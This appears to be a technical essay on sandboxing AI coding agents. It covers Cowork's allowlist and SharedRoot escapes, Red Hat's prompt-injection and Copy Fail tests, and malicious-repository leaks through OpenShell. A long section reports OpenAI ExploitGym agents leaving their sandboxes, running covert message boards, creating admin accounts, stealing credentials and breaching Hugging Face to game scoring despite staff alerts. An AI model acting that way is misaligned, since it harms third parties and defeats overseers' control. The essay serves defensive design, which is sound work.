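The same reasoning applies to GitHub, where an attacker can publish code as well as download it. Rehberger suspected that other addresses on claude.ai's list allowed similar leaks. Because the length of the list is a poor guide to its safety, a developer has to ask what an attacker with an account on each listed server could do there.

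For Cowork, Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and inspects more than the hostname. Each session has its own token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it. If hidden instructions tell the agent to make an upload that uses an attacker's key, the proxy rejects it. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Rehberger had recommended much the same limit in October, that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

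The check has to happen in the virtual machine on the user's side, because only there can a request be traced to the user's session. On Anthropic's servers, an upload from a hijacked Cowork session with the attacker's key looks the same as an ordinary upload by the attacker.

The new proxy closes one opening, but every other service on an allowlist needs a rule suited to what that service can do. Anthropic uses such a rule for GitHub in the cloud version of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the credential proxy also checks the content of each Git operation, for example to ensure that the agent pushes only to the branch chosen for the task. Code in the sandbox can therefore update the pull request but cannot use the GitHub token to push stolen files to a different branch, although it could still push them to the permitted one.

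### Why Cowork's agent loop moved out of the virtual machine

In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine along with the code it directed. OpenAI warns against putting both behind the same boundary, but Anthropic saw an advantage in it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can lead it to run a command unprotected. With Cowork's loop inside the virtual machine, nothing outside had the authority to make such an exception.

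This design was less reliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working and Claude could not help the user find the cause. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now respond even if the virtual machine crashes. According to Anthropic, the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach.

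That judgement is reasonable for code, but an agent can also act through tools outside the virtual machine. Anthropic separately moved local MCP servers, which are add-on programs, to the host. Inside the virtual machine they were hard to audit, sometimes broke after updates, and could not work with local programs such as databases. On the host, they can do whatever their own permissions allow, so a misled Claude could change a database through one of them without any code leaving the virtual machine.

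Anthropic treats local MCP servers like other software that a user chooses to install, and lets company administrators decide which ones to allow. It also sends tool calls through proxies that enforce file and network rules and can inspect results before the model receives them. For this part of Cowork, safety depends on each tool's permissions and on those checks, and the virtual machine adds little protection.

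### SharedRoot

Anthropic concludes from its failures that developers should be wary of components they build themselves. Hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have withstood years of attacks by capable opponents, and Anthropic reports that they held in all three products. The faults were in its own additions, such as the start-up sequence in Claude Code and the allowlist proxy in Cowork.

SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) supports this lesson. It describes a fault that the security firm Armadin found in the Windows version of Cowork, in a service that Anthropic had written itself to pass commands to the virtual machine. The service accepted commands from any program with Anthropic's signature and did not check two important settings. An attacker who got code into a signed program could obtain root access, the rights of a Linux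 administrator, inside the virtual machine and switch off its network filter.

Anthropic replied that the finding did not qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. This is a fair point about the user's files, which such an attacker could often read without Cowork. But the fault shows that the network limit depended on Anthropic's own service, even though Microsoft's hypervisor worked.

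SharedRoot is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account because the attack starts inside the virtual machine. Accomplish AI disclosed it on 23 July 2026, and it affects Cowork on a Mac when the agent runs locally. The company's researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. They told The Hacker News that the agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without a permission prompt.

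Cowork's design fault was giving its virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's entire file system. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that only the virtual machine's root account was supposed to have this access. The agent's code ran under an ordinary account that could access only the folders the user had connected. A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let that code become root and reach everything the logged-in user could, including cloud credentials and keys for logging in to other computers.

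Taking over the guest kernel was enough to reach the host's files, because they were already available inside the guest. Normally, an attacker would also have to escape the virtual machine. The guest kernel had become the real boundary between the agent and the Mac, so Cowork's file protection was closer to that of a process sandbox.

By contrast, Anthropic wrote in May that the workspace and a configuration folder were mounted and that nothing else on the host was visible. This was true for the agent's ordinary user account but not for root. Anthropic also counts six isolation mechanisms around Cowork's virtual machine, two of which operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if the agent gained root access. It kept the other four minimal because it expected the outer layers to provide most of the isolation. However, protection of the Mac's files depended on the separation between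 user accounts inside the guest.

SharedRoot therefore supports only part of Anthropic's claim. Apple's hypervisor held because the attack did not need to break it, and Anthropic itself chose to share the whole disk. But the guest's Linux kernel is also a standard component, and it failed. Despite long use against determined attackers, it still has flaws that let an ordinary user become root. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that such flaws appear regularly in the part of the kernel his team used, so patching one protects Cowork only until the next one appears.

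Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the folders the user has connected. An attacker with root access would then find no other files from the Mac to steal or change. Its fallback is to share the whole disk as read-only. That would prevent changes to the Mac but still let an attacker with root access read the credentials, so sharing only the connected folders is the better fix. The company also recommends tighter limits on what ordinary accounts in the guest can request from the kernel, which would make root access harder to gain.

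According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix. The latest version of Cowork runs the agent in the cloud by default, which puts the Mac's file system out of reach of this attack, but users who choose to run Cowork locally remain exposed. Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 people were exposed because they had been running local sessions on macOS. The estimate is not evidence that anyone attacked them.

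## Which attacks a virtual machine stops and which a network policy stops

Researchers got past Cowork's defences through an approved network address and, separately, through a flaw in a Linux kernel. In July 2026, Red Hat tried one attack of each kind against two protections, first with each protection alone and then with both together.

One was Kata Containers, which Red Hat sells as OpenShift sandboxed containers. It runs each pod (a container or small group of containers that start together) in a microVM with its own kernel. The other was OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that NVIDIA started. OpenShell shares a kernel with the agent and uses that kernel's Landlock feature to restrict files and its seccomp feature to restrict system calls. It sends every outgoing connection through a proxy, which refuses whatever the policy does not permit. The proxy can check the destination, the port,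 the program that opened the connection and, for web requests, the method and path.

### Red Hat's experiment

Red Hat (2026) set up three pods with the same coding agent, OpenCode, and the same model, Google's Gemma. The first ran in a Kata microVM with no egress filtering. The second ran in an OpenShell sandbox inside an ordinary container, with a policy that allowed connections only to the server that ran the model. The third ran the OpenShell sandbox inside a Kata microVM.

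Red Hat adapted the first attack from research that Microsoft had published in June, in which instructions hidden in GitHub pull requests led agents to leak secrets. In Red Hat's version, the patch was harmless, but its description contained instructions to read the agent's environment variables, which often include keys, and send them to a supposed compliance dashboard. The testers assumed that a model would sometimes obey, so they ran the upload command in each pod themselves instead of using a model. A small web server in the same cluster of machines logged whatever arrived.

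The second attack used CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux kernels released since 2017. The kernel keeps recently read files in memory, in the page cache, and containers started from the same image share these copies. Copy Fail lets an ordinary process change the cached copy of a file that it only has permission to read. The testers used it to overwrite part of a marker file. They then started a new container from the same image on the same machine and read the marker there to check whether the change had carried over.

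| Attack | Kata microVM only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload of environment variables | The listener received them | The proxy refused the connection | The proxy refused the connection |
| Copy Fail | The marker stayed intact | The marker changed in the other container | The marker stayed intact |
| Measured cost in time or memory | None reported | None reported | None reported |

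The upload left the microVM because Kata does not inspect traffic, and an upload is an ordinary use of the network. OpenShell's proxy blocked it because the listener's address was not in the policy. The proxy would have blocked it whether a person, a script or a misled model had started the command.

Copy Fail uses no network connection, so the proxy could not block it. Landlock did not stop it either, because the exploit needs only the kernel flaw and permission to read the file. Red Hat points out that OpenShell's proxy and supervisor share the kernel and page cache with the agent, so a similar exploit could alter OpenShell's code in memory. A later Red Hat announcement nevertheless describes OpenShell's file, system-call and network restrictions as "kernel isolation", although the agent shares that kernel with the host.

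In the microVM, the exploit failed early. Kata supplies the guest's files through virtiofs, a file-sharing system that keeps the host's page cache out of the guest's reach. The exploit could not change even the guest's own copy of the marker, so the experiment did not test what happens after an attacker takes over the guest kernel. Red Hat expects the hypervisor would still protect the host in that case.

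### What the experiment leaves open

Red Hat chose one attack for each layer, so it is not surprising that each layer stopped one and missed the other. The test covered only one agent, OpenCode, and the testers ran the commands themselves, so the test doesn't show how often OpenCode would have followed the hidden instructions or what it would have tried after the proxy refused it. Red Hat also has an interest in the result, since it sells OpenShift and calls itself "an active contributor" to OpenShell, but it published the configurations and attack files so others can repeat the test.

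The testers gave the Kata pod no egress rules, so its leak is not a flaw specific to virtual machines. Kubernetes, which manages the pods, can apply rules from outside a pod that restrict its traffic, and such a rule would probably have stopped the upload too.

An outside rule would also have the advantage of not depending on the guest kernel. In the combined set-up, OpenShell ran inside the microVM, where its proxy shared that kernel with the agent. An attacker who exploited the kernel might disable the proxy and then send data out through the microVM's unfiltered connection. Red Hat ran its two attacks separately and did not try this sequence. Armadin had found a similar weakness in Cowork, where root access inside the virtual machine was enough to switch off the network filter.

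### The argument for policy over stronger isolation

Some developers think better rules would do more for agents than stronger isolation. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) makes this argument for a process sandbox of the same name. Wang works for Multikernel, which publishes the sandbox, so Wang and Zheng are comparing their own design with its rivals.

Part of their argument is about speed. A coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and a developer will notice a delay of a few hundred milliseconds on each. Wang and Zheng put start-up time at about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 100 for a Firecracker microVM, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker running without administrator rights. They give no figure for Kata. The delay matters most when a runtime starts a new sandbox for every command, since a runtime that keeps one microVM open for the whole session incurs the delay only once.

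More importantly, Sandlock's rules can change during a run and differ between stages of a task, and a microVM alone offers neither control. Installing a project's packages requires the network, but running its tests often does not. Rules fixed before the agent starts have to allow for both steps. Sandlock lets the runtime detect when the test program starts and withdraw network access for the rest of the run. It can also split a task so that one stage reads a stranger's pull request without network access, while the stage with network access never receives the stranger's text. A prompt injection in that text would then have no way to send data out, even if the model followed it.

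Red Hat's first attack supports Wang and Zheng's argument, since a separate kernel made no difference to the leak. The second attack, Copy Fail, does not support it, because it succeeded while all of OpenShell's protections were active, and Sandlock depends on the same kernel mechanisms, Landlock and seccomp. Wang and Zheng explicitly assume that the host kernel is trustworthy and treat flaws in it as out of scope. Their argument is persuasive under that assumption, but it gives no reason to think that policy can replace a separate kernel.

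### When the policy permits the leak

Red Hat's policy was easy to enforce because it let the agent contact only its model. An agent under that policy could not fetch a repository, install a package or open a pull request. In *Thinking Outside The Box* (2026), Noy Pearl of the security firm Lasso tested OpenShell with the wider access that development work needs. Pearl examined NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running the OpenClaw agent inside OpenShell.

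In one scenario, a user asked the agent to start a project from a repository that turned out to be malicious. The agent ran the project's installation script, as developers routinely do. The script used programs that the policy allowed to contact GitHub, and published the agent's configuration file, including its keys, in a pull request to the attacker's repository. OpenClaw flagged it as malicious only after the script had published the keys.

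In the other scenario, a malicious package repeatedly sent the sandbox's recent command history to a Discord chat server. It also added text to SOUL.md, a file of instructions that OpenClaw follows in every session. The added text could therefore affect the agent's behaviour long after the original task, for example by making it prefer the attacker's packages in later projects.

OpenShell enforced its rules correctly both times. The data left through a service that the policy permitted, as it did in the uploads through Anthropic's own API address. A separate kernel would not have stopped either attack, because neither exploited a kernel flaw.

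NVIDIA told Lasso that the scenarios fell outside its vulnerability disclosure programme and that OpenShell is meant to limit the impact of prompt injection. OpenShell did limit the impact in that it kept the scripts off the host, but this did not protect the keys, which were inside the sandbox. Pearl was testing an early alpha version and had to make four changes by hand, such as installing a GitHub program and permitting another program to use Discord. Three of these addressed known gaps that NVIDIA fixed in later versions, and an ordinary user would have needed similar settings.

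A finer policy that limited GitHub writes to the user's own project would have stopped the script from opening a pull request in the attacker's repository. A read-only SOUL.md would have kept the agent's instructions intact. But Pearl acknowledged in an interview for TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* that users want an agent that can update its own instructions, and that preventing it from making those edits would make it clumsier to use.

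Pearl proposes checking the purpose of outgoing data. The runtime would track which sensitive files an agent had read and block the agent from sending material from them to an unfamiliar server. In unclear cases, a second model would compare the outgoing data with the user's request. GitHub would count as familiar in most development work, so stopping the GitHub leak might have depended on the second model's judgement. Lasso sells security for AI systems, and the interview includes no measurements of how well such a check works.

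A strict policy can also loosen over time. In OpenShell, which Red Hat ships as a developer preview, a sandbox starts with no outgoing access. When the proxy refuses a connection, its reply describes the missing rule, and the agent can propose that rule for approval. A developer can review the proposal from outside the sandbox, but many such requests could cause the same approval fatigue that Anthropic saw in Claude Code.

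Red Hat offers automatic approval of low-risk proposals after four checks. These cover access to addresses internal to the cloud provider, traffic to a credentialed host that the proxy can't inspect, and new destinations or request types that a program could use with its credentials. As Red Hat describes them, none of the four tests whether an attacker could receive stolen files at the new destination. In Lasso's first scenario, the script included the attacker's own GitHub credentials, so checks on the user's credentials might miss such a leak.

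### Threats that call for a separate kernel

Docker (2026) contradicts Red Hat's claim that OpenShell could not have blocked Copy Fail without breaking other software. Red Hat argues that the exploit enters through an encryption interface that legitimate programs use, but Docker changed Docker Engine's default rules so that containers can no longer open that interface. The first attempt disrupted many 32-bit programs because it also blocked an older system call that offered another route to the interface, and those programs needed the call for all their networking. The next version restored the call and used Linux's security modules, which can refuse the interface whichever call a program uses.

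Docker's defence leaves the older route open on hosts without a suitable security module, and Docker tells users that the real fix is a kernel patch. But the exploit became public before many Linux distributions had patches, so for several days a tighter policy was the quickest protection their users could install.

Nobody can write a rule against a flaw they don't know about. The faulty code behind Copy Fail was in the kernel for about nine years before anyone found it. During that time, a strict policy might have blocked the interface only because a particular agent happened not to need it. A separate kernel protects better against unknown flaws because the hypervisor remains as a second barrier. This matters especially to a provider that runs code for several customers on one machine.

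Models have also become better at finding such routes. In March, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reported that models escaped misconfigured containers but did not, as tested, escape through the harder kernel-level routes. The study, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the one behind SandboxEscapeBench. Newer results in the revised paper supersede that finding. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at least once in all 18 scenarios, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt instead of 2.5 million. All 14 of its failed attempts ended with a crashed sandbox.

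The result means that developers can no longer count on kernel exploits being too difficult for a model. A patched and carefully configured container might still contain the model, because SandboxEscapeBench plants its weaknesses deliberately. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as the minimum and to add container restrictions inside it, much as Red Hat did in its combined set-up.

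Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* applies the same scenarios to the company's own virtual machine product, which gives each workload its own kernel. Edera reports that the product blocked 16 of the 18 attacks and mitigated another. The company ran 14 of the attacks on a live system and judged the other four from the product's design. The blocked attacks relied on excessive privileges, flaws in the software that starts containers, or flaws in a shared kernel. Even with every Linux privilege, the attacking code controlled only its own virtual machine.

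The remaining attack succeeded because the testers had mounted the host's file system in the virtual machine. The mount let code in the virtual machine read the host's password file and change the host's scheduled jobs without breaking the hypervisor. SharedRoot depended on the same kind of mount.

Virtual machines themselves can also fail. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped three times from an ordinary virtual machine built with QEMU, a program that imitates hardware devices, and KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* reports that the model could not escape from Firecracker, which imitates far fewer devices, but crashed the host. Edera adds that Kata uses QEMU by default, so a developer who relies on Kata should check which program runs the virtual machine.

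## The Hugging Face breach from OpenAI's evaluation sandboxes

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a research environment at OpenAI and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test with its production safeguards switched off.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, and the agent has to exploit it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. It also left out the products' system prompts and the automatic review of risky tool calls. Most of the agents involved in the breach ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate.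 A few ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The intended boundary

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, and separate controls limited the container's network access. ExploitGym containers had no direct internet access. Agents still had to install software packages, so they could contact Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages from public registries, and it kept copies of them.

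OpenAI meant most agents to work in isolation from one another, but they all used one store, and many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credentials. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called the environment "highly isolated", but this was true only of direct connections.

### From a missing file to a message board

The trouble began in May, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file.

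Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credentials let them write to the service, so this first message board did not depend on any vulnerability. On 26 May, agents made Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and several cases of forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights in Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

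The agents' heavy use of Artifactory brought the service down late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an administrator account that the agents had created. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not yet know about the board or understand its importance, although the internal team had seen it in May and the responders had seen it in June.

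### From the restart to Hugging Face

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website through a different flaw in Artifactory. Later that day, they started a new message board by putting messages in folder names.

On 9 July, an agent gained root access on the virtual machine that hosted its container. A second agent did the same and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, and the agent went through Artifactory instead.

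On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose some of their own credentials, then used another flaw to run commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

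Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first noticed the attack through a system that uses language models to sort security signals. The company found no tampering with public models, datasets or applications. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces a later finding that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym.

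Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer concerned about its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape an Artifactory container, and took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

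OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### Boundaries that failed and boundaries that held

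| Boundary | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Container around each run | Two agents gained root access in the virtual machines that hosted their containers | Failed |
| Separation between runs | Agents exchanged messages, files and credentials through Artifactory | Failed |
| Block on direct internet access | The controls refused a direct connection, but agents sent traffic through Artifactory | Held, but agents went around it |
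| Artifactory's access controls | Agents got past them both before and after the rebuild | Failed |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Alerts came on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but staff let the run continue after the first | Detection worked; the first response did not |
| Hugging Face's internal systems | Agents moved from one worker to several clusters | Failed |
| Hugging Face's public models and packages | Hugging Face found no tampering | Held |
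| Modal's isolation between customers | Agents controlled one customer's container and got no further | Held |

A customer of Modal, the sandbox provider, ran a CyberGym application that executed code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login. OpenAI's agents found the application on 9 July, took control of its container and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* states that the code never left the customer's container and that no other customer's workload was affected.

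The isolation protected Modal and its other customers but could not protect Hugging Face, because the container could contact the internet. The agents needed only a machine with a more flexible connection than Artifactory offered. Modal advises customers to require authentication for anything they expose to the public and to allow only the outgoing connections the application needs.

### A package service with its own internet access

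The ban on internet access depended on the security of Artifactory, which could contact the internet. An agent that could not open an outside connection could send a request that made Artifactory open one. This is the confused deputy problem again, with a package service as the deputy. As Anthropic learned from Cowork, an allowlist entry grants every function of the listed service, and one of Artifactory's functions was to fetch material from elsewhere. Rapid7, a security firm, concludes that package mirrors, build systems and similar services are part of the security boundary whenever they sit between a capable agent and the internet.

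In early July, OpenAI closed the agents' route to administrator rights and narrowed the requests that agents could make. But Artifactory kept its internet access, so one more unknown flaw was enough to let the agents out again.

OpenAI could have used a package mirror with no internet connection and had a separate system fill it with approved packages. An agent that took over such a mirror could not use it to reach the internet, but could still tamper with software that other runs would install. Agents also attempted this in July by replacing a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled, although OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the replacement.

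Like Artifactory, OpenAI's web cache extended the agents' reach. OpenAI provided it so that some research runs could look things up online. In May, agents in one such run used the cache and user credentials that had been exposed to create a repository on Hugging Face, then built a small relay there for further web requests. At Hugging Face, the workers that processed strangers' datasets had credentials for other internal systems, so an attacker who took over one worker could reach those systems too.

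### Notes and keys that outlived the sandboxes

OpenAI could delete a container when its run ended, but Artifactory kept whatever the agents had stored there, so an agent could use a discovery made by another agent that had already stopped. A container reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, but not its messages on the board. In effect, the agents had created saved state that OpenAI's runtime did not manage.

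On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, including a signing key. They used it to create a new administrator credential. These agents had not taken part in the original break-in and did not have to repeat it to get access. During cleanup the next day, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

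Wiping the service on 6 July had erased the messages but not what the research model had learned during training, which took place in the weeks when the board and the internet route were both available. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that agents increasingly shared data through channels they were not supposed to use, and that training had reinforced this kind of behaviour. That may explain why the agents built a new board so quickly.

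Separate credentials for each run would have made the agents easier to trace and their access easier to revoke, but would not have isolated them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that posting on the main board required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Artifactory did not isolate its users' activity, so agents could notice one another's downloads even before they began to communicate. To prevent this, each run would need its own cache or a service that hides its activity from other runs.

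### Unsolved tasks and the growth of the board

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were probably impossible, since the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability.

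An agent with an impossible task had no legitimate way to succeed, and OpenAI had given many agents a large enough computing budget to keep trying for days. Agents were more likely to join the board when they used more reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and that they turned to more forbidden methods as they continued.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the board and about 1,300 transcripts. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

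Only a small share of the tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents that OpenAI had launched ever used the board, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that were well established there before the attack joined in. Agents usually found the board while they were already looking for a way to cheat, so this does not prove that the board persuaded them. The messages clearly influenced some agents, though. One hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued when another agent posted a "GO" message. A few others refused to take part.

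OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free model use, set the dates under review and could redact confidential material. The three investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. They warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. Their counts are therefore estimates, although they come from the original messages and transcripts.

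Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's first disclosure described an attempt to steal test solutions. The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flags, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags without attacking anyone.

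### OpenAI's remedies

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required a microVM for every workload in the research container service. It initially denied all outgoing connections from those workloads. It also cut off their access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the service. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

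The microVMs alone would not have closed the route through Artifactory, just as the microVM in Red Hat's experiment did not stop an ordinary upload. Removing Artifactory closed that route and took away the message board. However, agents can no longer install packages through Artifactory, so OpenAI has to supply those packages another way.

OpenAI's longer-term plan bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached internet service for workflows that need it. The plan also calls for two independent layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster, and for rules that prevent a compromised workload from changing its own limits. OpenAI says some of this work is complete and some is still in progress. The cached service will need particular care because it is another shared service between agents and the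 internet.

Other changes concern detection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announces that automated monitors must now check the written reasoning of capable models in all training and evaluations that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it applied them to an incident it had already studied. The pause rule may matter more, because staff who received the June alert understood much of what was happening and let the run continue.

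OpenAI also tested how much the missing production safeguards had mattered. In its preliminary experiments, a production harness and system prompt could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The technical report attributes the result to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to Codex's in another. The METR and Redwood team did not assess the safeguards, so the result rests on OpenAI's measurements alone.

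Even if the figure is right, the harm might not fall by the same factor. One agent started the main message board, and within hours more than 50 others were using it. When agents can share discoveries, a few bad runs can affect many others.

### A badly built sandbox or a more capable attacker

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, blames the sandbox. He scores it on a public scale from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox). He gives the network boundary a 2 because everything depended on one proxy, and credential handling a 0 or 1.

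He worked only from public disclosures that left out most of the design. He also describes the proxy as running in the sandbox, but OpenAI ran Artifactory as a separate service. His low score for credentials is based partly on credentials the agents stole outside OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report still supports much of his criticism. Many runs shared credentials, all of them relied on one service with internet access, and on 19 July agents exploited a kernel flaw that was already public.

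Others focus more on the models' capabilities. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) concludes that the best models, without extra guardrails, will find an exploit if one exists. He notes that JFrog credits OpenAI staff in its release notes with reporting eight vulnerabilities in Artifactory. Hugging Face says that a human attacker could have used the same flaws, but that agents test far more paths and replace failed ones faster. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

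The two explanations are compatible. The route through Artifactory was a design fault, and a mirror without internet access would have closed it however capable the model was. But a better design may not be enough. On 19 July, agents that had gained control of a cluster could change the network itself, and they created public load balancers that could have exposed internal systems to the internet. OpenAI's plan places a second set of controls outside the workloads' reach because network rules do little to stop an attacker who can rewrite them.

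Neither explanation accounts for why the agents' activity continued for weeks after people had noticed it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings and the gaps in monitoring and governance. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who argues that OpenAI relied on a risk assessment from the start of the test when it should have reassessed the task each time an agent gained a new ability. The discovery on 27 June that agents had found a route through the network was an obvious time to reassess.

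### What carries over to deployed runtimes

This incident happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI asked the agents to exploit software, switched off the safeguards that would normally block such work, and ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some for days. A developer who uses a commercial coding agent to fix a test faces a much lower risk of this kind of attack, though this incident isn't enough to estimate how much lower.

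The network design is much more common. Companies often give their build systems and coding agents an internal package mirror, and a mirror that downloads from public registries has the same double access as Artifactory. Shared caches, mounted folders and shared service accounts can also connect agents that are supposed to be separate. A developer can check for both faults by listing every service the sandbox can contact, what each of those services can contact, and what each keeps after the sandbox is gone.

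The May events are also closer to everyday use than the July attack. The agents were given a spreadsheet with inaccessible links and a task with a missing file, and a deployed agent could easily run into either problem. In the pull-request task, for example, the failing test might need a package that the company's mirror does not have. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken. A runtime can support this by letting the agent report a missing resource to a person and end the run, instead of giving it more time to find a way around the restriction.

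## Keeping keys outside the sandbox in Docker Sandboxes

The agents that attacked Hugging Face started with credentials from a public dataset and collected more from the servers they took over. One defence against such theft is to leave no keys where an agent's code can find them. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, puts each agent in a microVM and keeps the developer's API keys outside it. A credential proxy on the host adds the key to a request only after it has left the microVM.

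### How the proxy adds a key

In the pull-request task, the agent has to call a model, for example one of Anthropic's. Faisal (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*, describes the placeholder that lets it do so without a key:

1. The developer stores the key on the host with the command `sbx secret set`.
2. In the microVM, the agent prepares a request to Anthropic's API. Where the key belongs, it puts the placeholder `x-api-key: proxy-managed`.
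3. The request goes to the proxy, which checks the destination against the network policy.
4. If the developer has also approved that destination for this key, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

The proxy therefore decides both whether the sandbox may contact an address and whether a particular key may go there. For example, the agent may need to download packages from a public registry, but the registry should not receive the Anthropic key.

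As with OpenAI's separate agent loop, this prevents an attacker from stealing the key but not from using it. A malicious test in the microVM can read only the placeholder, but the proxy will add the real key to any request the test sends to Anthropic or GitHub. The attacker could run up a bill or, if the GitHub token allows it, delete a branch. This access ends when the sandbox stops, whereas a stolen key works until it expires or somebody revokes it.

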